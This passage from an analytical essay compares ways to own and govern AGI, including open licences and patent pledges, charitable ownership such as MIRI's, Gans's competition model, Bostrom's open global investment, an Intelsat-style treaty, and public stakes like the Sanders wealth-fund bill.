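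The Linux Foundation (2026) promotes OpenMDW, a permissive licence written for AI. It covers a model's weights, code, data and documentation together. In May 2026 Nvidia said it would use the licence for future releases in four model families. By the end of August, 12 groups of publishers had released 48 models or sets of models under it, according to *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (Cross, 2026).

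### Patent pledges

A copyright licence does not always settle patent rights. Programmers who wrote their own software implementing Numenta's theory could legally release it under the MIT licence, but Numenta warned in *What are the patent and licensing rules for my HTM implementation?* that this would be misleading because it held patents on the underlying technology.

A patent holder can solve this problem by promising not to sue. According to the Thousand Brains Project's *Our Licence and Patent Pledge Explained*, Numenta will not enforce the patents it lists against anyone unless that party or its affiliates assert their own patents against Numenta, its affiliates or its licensees. Google's *Open Patent Non-Assertion Pledge* has a similar condition. OpenAI's brief pledge of October 2024 does too, as reported in Law360's *OpenAI Says It Will Only Use Its Patents 'Defensively'* (2024).

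The Thousand Brains Project plans to keep patenting its discoveries and adding them to the pledge. Publishing an idea is normally enough to stop others from patenting it later, but patents also let their owner deter lawsuits by threatening to countersue, as large technology companies do. This threat does not work against firms that own patents but make no products, since there is nothing to countersue them over. A pledge also does not require the organisation making it to publish anything, so OpenAI can honour its own while keeping its weights and training methods secret.

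### The Shared AI License Foundation

In April 2026 a group of companies went further and licensed their patents to each other through the Shared AI License Foundation (SAIL). The founders were Anthropic, Genentech, IBM, Meta and Microsoft. According to ip fray's *IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic among founders of first-ever patent licensing group* (2026), Block and Figma also joined as members, and eBay and TD Bank as observers on the board. Calvin and Leung had described this kind of patent pooling in 2020 as one possible future for AI patents.

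SAIL covers patents on foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built, and on the software that supports them. It excludes hardware, user applications and uses of a model in a particular field. Each member pays $25,000 a year, or less if it is a smaller company, and owes no royalties. CMS's *Patent Licensing for AI Foundation Models* (2026) calls it a patent pool. Scherer (2026), in *Foundational AI patent commons may add fuel to race for market leadership*, says it isn't one, because there are no royalties.

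By Scherer's figures, IBM supplies about 60% of the qualifying patents, Microsoft 32% and Anthropic 0.3%. But about 41% of Anthropic's small portfolio qualifies, compared with 4.3% of IBM's, 3% of Microsoft's and 1.7% of Meta's.

OpenAI, Alphabet, Nvidia and xAI did not join SAIL. They did not explain why, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution suggested that several leading companies see their proprietary tools as an advantage. No Chinese company has joined either. SAIL's manager, Linda Biel, had not ruled them out, but did not want to admit companies with a history of ignoring intellectual property rights. Yehua Zhang, a Chinese patent lawyer, urged China's government to set up a similar pool. Scherer (2026) reported in *Microsoft's Choi says AI needs new IP playbook* that SAIL was still looking for members in late May.

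SAIL is modelled on the Open Invention Network, whose thousands of members agree not to use their patents against Linux. SAIL is less open than this comparison suggests, because Linux is free to everyone and SAIL's licence covers only its members. Members cannot sublicense the patents, so one that released an open model could not simply pass on its patent rights to the people who downloaded it. SAIL should reduce lawsuits between its members, but it does not open any designs.

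### Donors

A developer who gives a design away earns no licence fees from it, so funders need another reason to pay. In 2008 Goertzel's company Novamente and the Singularity Institute, the charity that Yudkowsky co-founded, donated OpenCog's seed money. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, says that the institute's support was essential at the start but shrank substantially after a change of leadership. By October 2010 the institute had decided that OpenCog was outside its focus, and by 2012 it preferred closed approaches to AGI, according to Goertzel and Pitt.

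OpenCog relied on several other sources of funding. LittleSis lists Hanson Robotics, SingularityNET, Hong Kong government grants through a university, and the Jeffrey Epstein Foundation among its supporters. According to a notice on OpenCog's main code repository, the repository has been obsolete since 2021 and some of the code no longer compiles. The developers had moved the most active parts elsewhere, and Goertzel was already working on a successor, Hyperon. The licence still lets anyone use the old code but does not require anyone to maintain it.

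The Thousand Brains Project has had steadier backing so far. The Gates Foundation gave Numenta $2.7 million for the work, according to Semafor's *The Gates Foundation backs an AI wildcard*. Numenta released the code under the MIT licence in November 2024 and made the project an independent nonprofit in January 2025, so its commitment to openness is about two years old.

Charities can commit far more money to AGI than OpenCog received. In *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network* (2026), Goertzel wrote that the Astera Institute, a nonprofit founded by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, had committed more than $1 billion to AGI research. That is still less than 1% of what Anthropic had raised by October 2026. The programme is too new to show how long the money will last, and Astera's commitment to fund research does not by itself oblige it to release the results.

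Goertzel used to think that some backers were too rich or too idealistic for a large company to buy. In 2016 he gave OpenAI as an example of the rich kind, and three years later it set up its capped-profit company. He now writes that he could tell from OpenAI's first website how open it would be, and that trusting founders does not work under sustained pressure from investors. He plans for his new organisation, OpenBGI, to have a foundation that permanently controls the mission and the open source code, and a separate commercial arm. He was still looking for investors when he announced it.

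### Companies that release models while it suits them

A company may release a model because it makes its money from something else. Meta, which sells advertising, released Llama 2 in 2023, though widely used applications needed a special licence, according to *Top companies launch the AI Alliance*. In July 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that releasing Llama did not undercut the company's revenue, because Meta did not sell access to models. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed platform in the way that Meta's apps depend on Apple's phones.

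These business reasons are sensible, but they last only as long as the business stays the same. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to release, citing the safety risks of superintelligence, and the company has since moved towards closed models. Its largely unqualified commitment to open release had lasted about two years from Llama 2, and one year from his fullest defence of it. Meta still joined SAIL in 2026, which shows that sharing patents has little to do with sharing models.

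People who downloaded Llama can go on using it, but that is less reassuring than it would be with ordinary software, which volunteers can keep improving for decades. Volunteers can adapt an old model too, but a much better one usually needs a new and expensive training run, so users of open weights depend on somebody to keep paying for new versions.

Nvidia has a more durable motive, because it sells the chips that run AI models and gains when more people use them. Other companies cite security. Defense One (2026) reported in July that the members of a new group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, see open models as a way for any defender to study and adapt their tools without relying on a single supplier.

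Chinese laboratories give both commercial and cultural reasons for releasing models freely. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, has said that free models bring customers to its cloud computing service. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that secrecy gives only a temporary lead over competitors, and that openness earns respect and helps attract talented staff. Both companies began releasing weights in 2023 and have done so for longer than Meta did before it changed its policy. But Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model when it came out in 2025, and sold access to it through its cloud service.

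## The case for a charity as owner

A company that gives its models away can stop when its interests change, as Meta did. Supporters of charitable ownership want to remove the shareholders who would gain from such a change. Their main argument comes from a theory that the legal scholar Henry Hansmann published in 1980 about services like famine relief and nursing care.

### Contract failure

Hansmann wanted to explain why nonprofits survive in a market economy. Buyers can usually protect themselves by comparing products and refusing to pay for bad ones. In some trades, though, they cannot tell whether the seller delivered what it promised. Hansmann called the result contract failure, in which a contract gives buyers little protection and a seller who wants more profit can cut corners unnoticed.

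A nonprofit's managers could cut corners too, but the non-distribution constraint stops them from taking the savings as profit. People who cannot check the work therefore have some reason to prefer a nonprofit. *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) gives colleges as an example.

*Reforming Nonprofit Corporation Law* (Hansmann, 1981) illustrated the theory with three kinds of case. In third-party payment, one person pays and another receives. *Assessing the "Contract Failure" Explanation for Nonprofit Organizations and Their Tax-Exempt Status* gives the example of a donor to famine relief abroad, who cannot easily see whether the food arrived. With a public good, such as a radio broadcast, everyone benefits whether or not they paid, so donors cannot tell what their money added. Complex personal services, such as nursing care, are hard to judge even for the people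 who receive them.

### Why AGI might fit the theory

AI customers can check many things themselves, such as whether the code they asked for runs, but they cannot easily judge how thoroughly the developer looked for rare but dangerous behaviour, or whether a more capable version will still follow instructions. A serious failure might be the first sign that the developer cut corners, and a refund would then do little to repair the harm.

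AGI safety is a public good, because everyone bears the risk and most of the people affected will not be customers. Customers pay for useful answers, so an owner that skimps on safety saves money and may lose few sales. A charity's directors could not take those savings as profit, so they have less reason to skimp.

Hansmann's theory applies less well to people who never buy AI. His buyers use the nonprofit form as a signal when they decide whom to pay, and these people have no such decision to make. The signal could still guide donors, researchers choosing an employer and governments deciding whom to trust. *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* argues that contract failure explains donors' needs and only confuses the analysis of nonprofits that serve customers. On that view, the theory suits an AGI charity funded by gifts, because its donors are buying safety on everyone's behalf, but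 fits one funded by subscriptions poorly.

Scholars also dispute whether the non-distribution constraint makes managers more honest. *Rethinking the contract-failure theory* (2026) finds that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy, and calls it a mistake to compare only what nonprofit and for-profit managers would gain from cheating. A nonprofit manager might gain less but also risk less, for example if nobody is watching closely. With AGI, the temptation may be fame and power rather than money. The first people to build it could expect both, and the constraint does not limit either one.

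### Cheaper access

A charity could also charge less. In *Price of Intelligence*, Lehr and Restrepo (2025) worked out what a socially minded firm should charge if it had a monopoly over an AI that can replace human labour. In simplified form, their rule is (P − C)/P = M/e, where P is the price, C is the cost of supplying one more unit, and e measures how strongly customers respond to price. M is 1 for a firm that wants only profit and falls towards 0 as the firm cares more about overall efficiency.

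If C is $10 and e is 2, the profit-seeking firm charges $20. A firm with M at one half charges about $13.33, and one with M at 0 charges $10. Lehr and Restrepo applied their full model to 525 occupations, assuming an AI could do each job at half the cost of a worker. In every case, the efficiency gains from a lower price far outweighed concerns about inequality. But a firm that mainly wanted to avoid disrupting workers' lives would at first charge more than a profit-seeking one.

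The firms in the model care about profit as well as welfare, so a charity could price closer to cost, C, than they do. But a price equal to C contributes nothing towards the cost of developing the system. The model also leaves out existential risk, and a charity that thought its AI was dangerous might not want more people to use it.

### Why the Singularity Institute kept its AI closed

A charity can have public aims without publishing its designs. The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the longest-running example. According to MIRI (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to create smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to the problem of making such AI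 safe.

Outsiders soon urged it to be open. In an April 2001 message, reposted by a mailing-list user called Arctic Fox (2001), Adrian Tymes argued that nobody finishes a complex system without publishing notes detailed enough for others to build it. Developers who keep a design in their heads, he said, can fool themselves about how complete it is. Tymes had found flaws in a calculator for plasma engines only after posting it online, though as far as he knew no reader had spotted them.

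That July, another correspondent asked why the institute had no project on SourceForge, a website for open source software. Yudkowsky replied, in an email headed *Re: question for the singularity institute people*, that it might release some of its tools but that the AI itself was unsuitable. He had once planned to make the AI open source too, but changed his mind after reading Eric Raymond, a well-known writer on the subject. He gave three reasons:

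- Open source works best when developers already understand what they are building. Linux, for instance, was not the first version of Unix.
- Volunteers want running code that does something impressive, and an AGI might need a great deal of work before it did anything.
- Open source suits a loosely coordinated team, while an AGI would probably need a very close-knit one, especially early on.

These are practical points about writing software, and none concerns danger. They would apply equally to a company, so they support a small closed team more than they support a charity. The first point is still a good answer to Goertzel's later comparison between AGI and Linux, because Linux's developers had an existing system to imitate.

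### MIRI's decision to stop publishing by default

The argument from danger came later, in November 2018, when MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, announced that the institute would keep most new results private unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a particular safety benefit. Soares (2018) explained in *2018 Update* that MIRI wanted to understand basic concepts such as what it means to aim a powerful AI at a goal. He could not predict whether a better understanding would also help people build more powerful AI.

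He compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic lets a computer put limits on its rounding errors, and nobody can use it to speed up ordinary calculations, so MIRI would want to publish a discovery like that as widely as possible. Probability theory cannot recognise a picture of a cat by itself, but it was central to developing machine learning programs that can. It might take years to find out which kind of discovery MIRI had made, and MIRI could not take back a published result.

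Soares also thought secrecy would speed up the research. MIRI's researchers had been avoiding ideas that might be dangerous to share, and they reported thinking more freely in closed rooms and retreats. Secrecy would also let them spend less time explaining half-finished ideas to people who had little use for them. He pointed out that Michael Faraday's notebooks on electromagnetism were much less useful to other scientists than the equations James Clerk Maxwell later drew from them.

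Soares acknowledged that the drawbacks were considerable. MIRI would get less feedback, find it harder to recruit and assess researchers, and do less to help scientists elsewhere. Donors would also find it harder to know whether the work deserved support, which is a problem for the case for charities. According to the theory of contract failure, people trust a charity partly because they cannot inspect its work. MIRI was giving donors even less to inspect, so they would have to rely almost entirely on its reputation and legal form.

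Still, a closed charity can hold back a dangerous design just as a closed company can, and it has no shareholders pressing it to sell the design. OpenAI was moving in a similar direction. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) noted that OpenAI, in its charter, expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, thought MIRI's decision would at least help others learn what happens when a research group takes such a step.

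### What MIRI has done since

In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research effort MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. Secrecy may have contributed to the failure, or the problem may have been too hard, but outsiders saw too little of the work to judge.

In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Much of its work is now public, including Yudkowsky and Soares's bestselling 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and a draft international agreement from its governance team. MIRI (2025) still supported a small amount of technical research into making AI safe.

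An institute that began by trying to speed up AI now campaigns to stop it. Shareholders who had paid for an AGI would probably never have allowed that change. The freedom to make it is an advantage of charitable ownership if there is a serious chance that the right decision is not to build AGI.

MIRI's finances show how small such a charity can be. It expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025, and a December fundraiser raised $3.4 million of its $6 million target. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) then reported gifts of $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. That money is plenty for a campaign, but by October 2026 Anthropic had raised about 20,000 times MIRI's annual spending.

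### A model in which the charity fails

Even a well-funded and trustworthy charity would face competition. In *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?*, the economist Joshua Gans (2025) assumed favourable conditions for a socially minded developer and concluded that it still could not control the harm from AGI. Such a developer could be a charity, though it need not be one in law.

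Gans assumes that AGI is dangerous, that a safe version is possible, and that some funders will give up profit to support it. The charity wants as few people as possible to use unrestricted AGI, which lacks the safe version's limits. To break even, it must cover the cost of development with sales of safe AGI. Companies, which care only about profit, can also develop AGI at considerable cost. Some customers will pay extra for the unrestricted version, and others don't mind which they get.

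Gans, in *Would OpenAI's High-Minded Goals have ever worked?*, explains the reasoning without the mathematics. A company with no competitors would sell both a safe version and an unrestricted one, and charge more for the unrestricted one. Suppose 60 customers would each pay $6 for either version, while another 40 would pay $6 for the safe version and $10 for the unrestricted one. The company earns $760 by selling the safe version to the 60 and the unrestricted version to the 40. A charity that sells only the safe version earns $600 from the same 100 customers. If development costs $700, only the company can cover the cost. If it costs $500, both can enter the race, but the company has more to gain from winning and will probably spend more.

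The charity might still develop AGI first by luck. A company that followed would then have to compete with a safe product already on sale. If it could not expect to recover its costs, it would stay out of the market and the charity would have succeeded. Gans thinks the company would more likely enter and sell only the unrestricted version. Competition would lower the price of that version, so more people would use it. Keeping the charity's own price high would not change this, and cutting it would make the company cut its price too. A charity that foresaw this would have little reason to try hard to be first.

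In the 2023 abstract of *Can Socially-Minded Governance Control the AGI Beast?*, Gans wrote that a charity competing with companies would have "neither the incentive nor ability" to minimise the use of unrestricted AGI. He softened this claim in the version that *Management Science* published, *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?*, in which the charity can do so, but only at a prohibitive financial cost.

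### Which assumption a defender could reject

Someone who wants a charity to own AGI could first challenge the requirement that it break even. A donor who accepted permanent losses could pay for the price cuts that Gans considers prohibitive. But donations so far have been tiny compared with what companies have raised, so this argument depends on a donor who has not yet appeared.

A second option is to remove the competing companies by law. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests converting the core AI laboratories into not-for-profit bodies with collective ownership. The charity would then have no profit-seeking rivals, at least in countries that adopted the policy. Governments could also ban unrestricted AGI, regardless of who made it. In either case, much of the effect would come from the law, which a single charity could not bring about by owning a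 design.

Gans assumes that an ordinary market will exist after someone builds AGI, with two sellers able to offer it at once. This is the assumption most open to doubt. If the first AGI were powerful enough to stop anyone from building another, a charity that built it first would not have to compete afterwards. But the charity would still have to build it first with less money, and everyone else would have to trust a small group with enormous power.

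This belief could also make the race more dangerous. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes "benevolent preemption", in which a developer hurries because it thinks its rivals are less careful. When several developers reason this way, they all speed up and the total risk rises. A charity could easily reason this way too, because its staff may have joined to make AGI safe. Gans expects a charity to make little difference to the outcome, but a charity that hurried for this reason could make it worse.

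Under other assumptions about the race, a cautious developer can be more useful. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that entry by a cautious public developer can improve welfare in some environments. This result supports public ownership more than charitable ownership, because a state can afford losses that would close a charity. Gans himself accepts that a socially minded developer might make safe products a little easier to produce, which would give companies a reason to sell them. A charity could do that without owning an AGI, by giving companies safety methods.

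### Who watches the directors

Shareholders lose money when directors waste it, so they have a reason to pay attention, and they can vote the directors out. Nobody has the same financial reason to watch a charity's board. CLS Blue Sky Blog describes it as a puzzle that nonprofits do so well despite the inefficiencies that come from a lack of shareholder control. Donors can stop giving, but that matters less to a charity with large reserves or paying customers.

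Shareholders would not necessarily be good guardians of AGI, since they might complain about too much caution as much as about waste. But without them, a board could become careless or defer too readily to a founder, and secrecy would make either problem harder to notice.

Defenders of charities reply that US state attorneys general supervise them and can sue to protect their charitable purpose. OpenAI is the main test. In April 2025, legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware to oppose its planned restructuring. Not for Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025) pointed out that OpenAI's legal purpose concerned who would benefit from AGI, not building it. According to 80,000 Hours' *Did OpenAI give up, or is this just a new trap?*, pressure from the attorneys general appears to have forced OpenAI to reverse its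 plan to sideline the nonprofit.

That dispute was about a public corporate plan, which lawyers could assess. An attorney general would find it much harder to discover that a closed charity had skipped a safety test or misjudged a dangerous result. An attorney general can stop directors from diverting a charity's assets, but has much less power over directors who pursue its stated purpose with bad judgement. Agafonow and Pérez conclude that OpenAI's safeguards against interference by its financial backers failed.

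## The case for ownership by the public

A charity may work on everyone's behalf, but the public owns no part of it and cannot vote out its directors. Supporters of public ownership want people to have an actual claim on an AGI, but they disagree about how to provide one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom would let people and governments worldwide buy shares in the company that builds it. Others want one or more governments to own the project, or to take a stake in the existing AI companies.

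### Open global investment

In the model that Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, describes, one or more companies develop AGI under these conditions:

- The company lists its shares on a stock exchange. It could be an ordinary company or a public benefit corporation.
- People, pension funds and governments from many countries buy the shares, including governments that the host country considers rivals. A limit, perhaps 20%, stops any one country from buying too much. Ideally, charities hold a significant portion.
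- The host government promises not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it or make foreigners sell their shares. The company keeps some data centres abroad to make seizure harder.
- The board meets more often than usual and has its own resources for checking what the company does.
- The host government still regulates the company. It can ban an unsafe product, vet staff, or stop development until the company meets safety standards.

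Bostrom takes no position on how many companies there should be. A single company with a large lead could pause development at a dangerous point without being overtaken, and governments could protect its lead by denying rivals advanced chips. Several companies would compete on price and quality, as they do now, but each would find it harder to slow down.

He claims three main advantages. The first is that the model relies on property and company law, which courts have applied for generations, while a new institution designed for AGI would be untested. The second is that it gives powerful people a selfish reason to leave the company alone, since politicians and wealthy families who held shares would lose money if a government seized it. Multinational companies already bring in prominent local families as co-investors for this reason when they build in countries with weak courts. A foreign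 government with shares would also have somewhat less reason to race against the company or sabotage it. The third is that the model needs no treaty and little public money, because private investors can supply the capital. Anthropic's public offering has since brought the industry a little closer to this model.

The promise not to expropriate is the hardest part to make believable. Bostrom's most drastic suggestion is to build data centres that run only while enough countries keep sending them a coded message. If nine countries held keys and the data centres needed messages from four of them, any six countries could shut them down by staying silent. An American government seems unlikely to accept this once it thinks AGI is vital to its security.

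Bostrom calls the model "very imperfect". He expects China to continue its own projects even if it owns shares, because the United States could still refuse to sell it the most capable systems. Regulators may not keep up with rapid progress, so the government might need to place officials inside the company, which could worry investors. A public listing would also force the company to disclose sensitive information. He intends the model only for the period before superintelligence, after which people may need quite different institutions.

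### How each arrangement would divide a trillion dollars

Suppose an AGI built in the United States, a country of 340 million people, earns a profit of $1 trillion in a year. A company that owned it would pay a fifth of that profit in US tax and distribute the rest to its shareholders, who have one vote per share. The shareholdings in the table are invented.

| | Wide shareholding | National project | Closely held company |
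|---|---|---|---|
| US government | $200 billion in tax, no votes | $1,000 billion, all the votes | $200 billion in tax, no votes |
| Founders, staff and early investors | $160 billion, 20% of votes | Nothing | $720 billion, 90% of votes |
| Other American shareholders | $320 billion, 40% of votes | Nothing | Nothing |
| Foreign shareholders, including governments | $280 billion, 35% of votes | Nothing | $80 billion, 10% of votes |
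| Charities | $40 billion, 5% of votes | Nothing | Nothing |

An American without savings does best under the national project. If the government divided the whole profit equally, each American would get about $2,900, compared with about $590 if it divided the tax from either kind of company. Foreigners do best under wide shareholding, which would give them $280 billion, an average of about $36 each, though most of it would go to people and countries with money to invest.

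Bostrom argues that wide shareholding would spread ownership more equally across the world than a national project would. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. He estimates the coefficient for global share ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92. If every American had an equal stake in a national project and nobody else had any, 4.2% of the world's people would own everything, and the coefficient would be about 0.96 (1 − 0.042).

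This comparison assumes that AGI shares would be distributed like shares in general, but founders and early investors usually own a large part of a young company. If a tiny group held a fraction f of the shares and the rest followed the general pattern, the coefficient would be roughly f + 0.91(1 − f). This exceeds 0.96 when f is a little over half, so ownership of a company that still belonged mostly to its founders would be less equal than ownership of the national project.

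Votes could be much more concentrated than profits. Bostrom suggests three classes of share, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each, and says the founders might receive the third. If they held one share in every hundred and everyone else held ten-vote shares, the founders would have 1,000 votes for every 990 held by others, so they would control the company while receiving 1% of the dividends. Bostrom says his numbers are illustrative and that votes should ideally be widely spread, but listing a company does nothing to ensure this.

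### People without savings

The most obvious objection to selling shares is that billions of people cannot afford them. Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but thinks they would have even less under an American national project or a private company. Governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares for them and let them decide how to vote, but the governments of the poorest countries also have the least to invest. Giving those countries free shares would be better, though existing shareholders would bear the cost.

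People who do own shares often let someone else vote for them. Bostrom cites an estimate that three asset managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about 25% of the votes in the largest American companies. He compares this to representative democracy, where citizens also let a few people decide for them. But citizens have one vote each, while investors have votes in proportion to the money they invest. He argues more convincingly that shareholders would control only the company, and elected governments would still set the rules it has to follow.

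Some critics also object to protecting the fortunes of founders and early investors who they believe made the world more dangerous. A government could raise ordinary taxes on enormous gains and still keep to the model, but a rate close to 100% would amount to expropriation. Promising investors not to expropriate therefore limits how much a government could redistribute later, when profits might be far larger than anyone expected.

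### What the Manhattan Project, CERN and Intelsat owned

People who want governments to own AGI usually point to one of three earlier projects. One is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The US government owned the factories and the weapons, and hired companies such as DuPont to run some of the plants. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew of the project, and Harry Truman, the vice president, learned of it only after President Roosevelt died. Britain and Canada contributed scientists, but in 1946 Congress passed a law that ended most sharing of nuclear information with them.

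CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics, belongs to its member states, which fund it jointly. It owns its accelerators, including the Large Hadron Collider, and its founding convention requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. States could fund an AGI project jointly in the same way, but Bostrom thinks that similar openness and an international staff would make it very hard to protect the model from spies.

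Intelsat ran a global network of communications satellites from 1964. Member countries were shareholders and earned a return. Their votes depended mainly on how much they invested and how much they used the system, though one of its two governing chambers gave each country one vote. The United States dominated at first, but other members gained power over time. Intelsat later became a private company, and its shares traded publicly between 2013 and 2020.

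None of these forms of ownership stops a rival from building its own system. For example, the Soviet Union set up Intersputnik, a satellite network that competed with Intelsat. If there should be only one AGI project, governments would also have to ban the others, whoever owned the first.

Bostrom concedes that the international versions have some advantages. A CERN for AGI could be fairer than a national project and more acceptable to other great powers. Governments might see an Intelsat for AGI as a more legitimate way to bring in a new era than an American company. Governments would also have a better chance of protecting their share of the profits from US tax.

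### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought, a research organisation, has worked out the Intelsat idea in the most detail. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty, though it warns that many of the specifics are probably wrong. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Forethought chose the last four because the supply chain for advanced chips depends on them. Taiwan is also essential to chipmaking, but it would not be a founder, in the hope that China would join. Taiwan could join later.

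The project would own the models and all other intellectual property. It would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to do the work, and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than the companies could otherwise manage. Members would ban other training runs above 10²⁷ calculations unless the project approved them.

The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Countries that obeyed the limit on training would share another 10%, half of it divided equally and half by population. This partly answers the objection about people without savings, because their countries would not have to buy in. Later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23%, but companies would get no votes.

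Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States could block any major decision, but would need the support of at least five other founders to pass one.

The second condition is important because the United States could end up with more than two-thirds of the vote. If companies bought the whole 23%, it would hold 52 of the 77 voting shares, or 67.5%. The consent of the other founders would then be the only check left on American control, but the draft treaty doesn't require it. The draft requires only two-thirds of the vote, so the United States could make every decision alone.

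Forethought also proposes putting half the computing power outside the United States and giving every founder a switch that could shut down the data centres. The project would encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, if this is technically possible, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. These measures should make it harder for one country to seize the project, although a country with the chips and the engineers might eventually bypass them.

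### Power and delay

A government already has an army, a police force and the power to tax. If it also owned an AGI that could do much of the work of soldiers and officials, its leaders would need fewer people to obey them, and refusing orders is one of the main ways people have resisted dictators. Bostrom thinks private ownership gives some protection, because both the company and the government would have to agree before anything went ahead. In a national project, the government's agreement would be enough.

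Forethought proposes that democracies share control of AGI. Each country would insist on checks because it would fear domination by the others, and few democratic leaders want to be dictators. But an international monopoly would still be more centralised than a regulated industry, and Forethought lists concentration of power among its main worries.

Its other worries include bureaucracy and poor decisions, and here the case against an international project is strong. When Bostrom wrote, no government or international body was publicly known to run a leading AGI project. Negotiating a treaty could take years, and companies would keep improving their models in the meantime. Forethought would start with a small group of countries, as Intelsat did, and let others join later. It also argues that countries would behave very differently if they believed AGI was close, since those left out might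 lose all their power. That is plausible, but countries might then find the political will only when little time was left to build the institution. Forethought's more modest reason for drafting a plan in advance is that it would help with this problem.

### Proposals to take shares in AI companies

Governments could also leave development to companies and take some of the shares. Aguirre (2025) suggested in *Keep the Future Human* that a government tax AI companies and put part of the money into a fund that holds their stock and pays dividends to the public. He also mentioned a more radical version, a fund that all humans would own jointly. Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, doesn't want anyone to build AGI for now. He recommends public stakes, along with AI systems developed by governments and nonprofits, as ways to share the gains from less powerful tools.

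American politicians took up the idea of public stakes in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been privately suggesting a government stake to the Trump administration for months. In April, OpenAI published a proposal for a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake, including "those not invested in financial markets" (quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*).

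A bill Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June would make AI companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales hand over half their shares to a sovereign wealth fund as a one-time tax. According to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the fund would be worth about $7 trillion and pay out 5% a year. That is $350 billion, or just over $1,000 for each American. Companies with other large businesses would have to separate them from their AI business.

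Seven commissioners would vote the public's shares. The president would nominate the commissioners from a list that Congress supplies, and the Senate would have to confirm them. The bill's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, says that a company must hand over its shares in exact proportion to those outstanding. The fund should therefore get half of any special voting shares too, so founders could not keep control as they could under Bostrom's share classes. With half the votes, the commissioners could block any decision that needed a majority, but they would need another shareholder's support to pass one.

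President Trump preferred voluntary stakes and described the idea to reporters in June as "a partnership with the American public". Axios' *Trump* (2026) put the stakes under discussion at 1% to 5%. In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the government a 5% stake, though Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as very preliminary. OpenAI hoped other companies would do the same, but Google, Meta and Anthropic had not said they would, according to Tom's Hardware.

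Small stakes would pay each person little. A 2% stake in a company worth $3 trillion is $60 billion, as Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculated. If a fund paid out 5% of that each year, as in Sanders's plan, every American would get about $9. A stake of this size would also carry too few votes to change how the company behaved, so it would give the public much less control than the Sanders bill would.

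The Sanders bill, however, is what Bostrom's investors would fear. It would take half of a company from people who had bought shares under the old rules, and half of every later company that grew large enough. Investors who expected this would presumably pay less for shares. The bill might also be unlawful. IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026) reports a warning from the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, that companies or shareholders could challenge the transfer as unconstitutional.

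### Governments that regulate what they own

A government with shares in an AI company makes money when the company grows, so it may hesitate to delay a profitable model that its own safety officials distrust. Tom's Hardware noted that OpenAI's offer of a 5% stake became public days after Washington delayed the release of GPT-5.6. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want a government shareholder as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit.

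The Sanders bill tries to reduce this conflict. Its commissioners would have to promote public safety, workers' welfare and fair competition as well as the fund's finances. One of them would be an expert on AI safety, and the fund could not bail out AI companies. But the public would still receive larger payments when share prices rose. Voters who relied on those payments might oppose a pause in AI development even if the commissioners favoured one.

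The government's existing investments suggest how it might manage a stake. By mid-2026 it had announced about 30 deals for shares in companies and owned 10% of the chipmaker Intel, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. The Intel stake rose in value from $8.9 billion to $42 billion, but Fortune (2026) found in July that this gain appeared in no budget document, because federal rules count the purchase of shares as spending and provide almost no way to record the returns. Stakes in companies that are not publicly traded had no public securities filings. These gaps make it hard for citizens to trace the government's shares and hold it to account for them.

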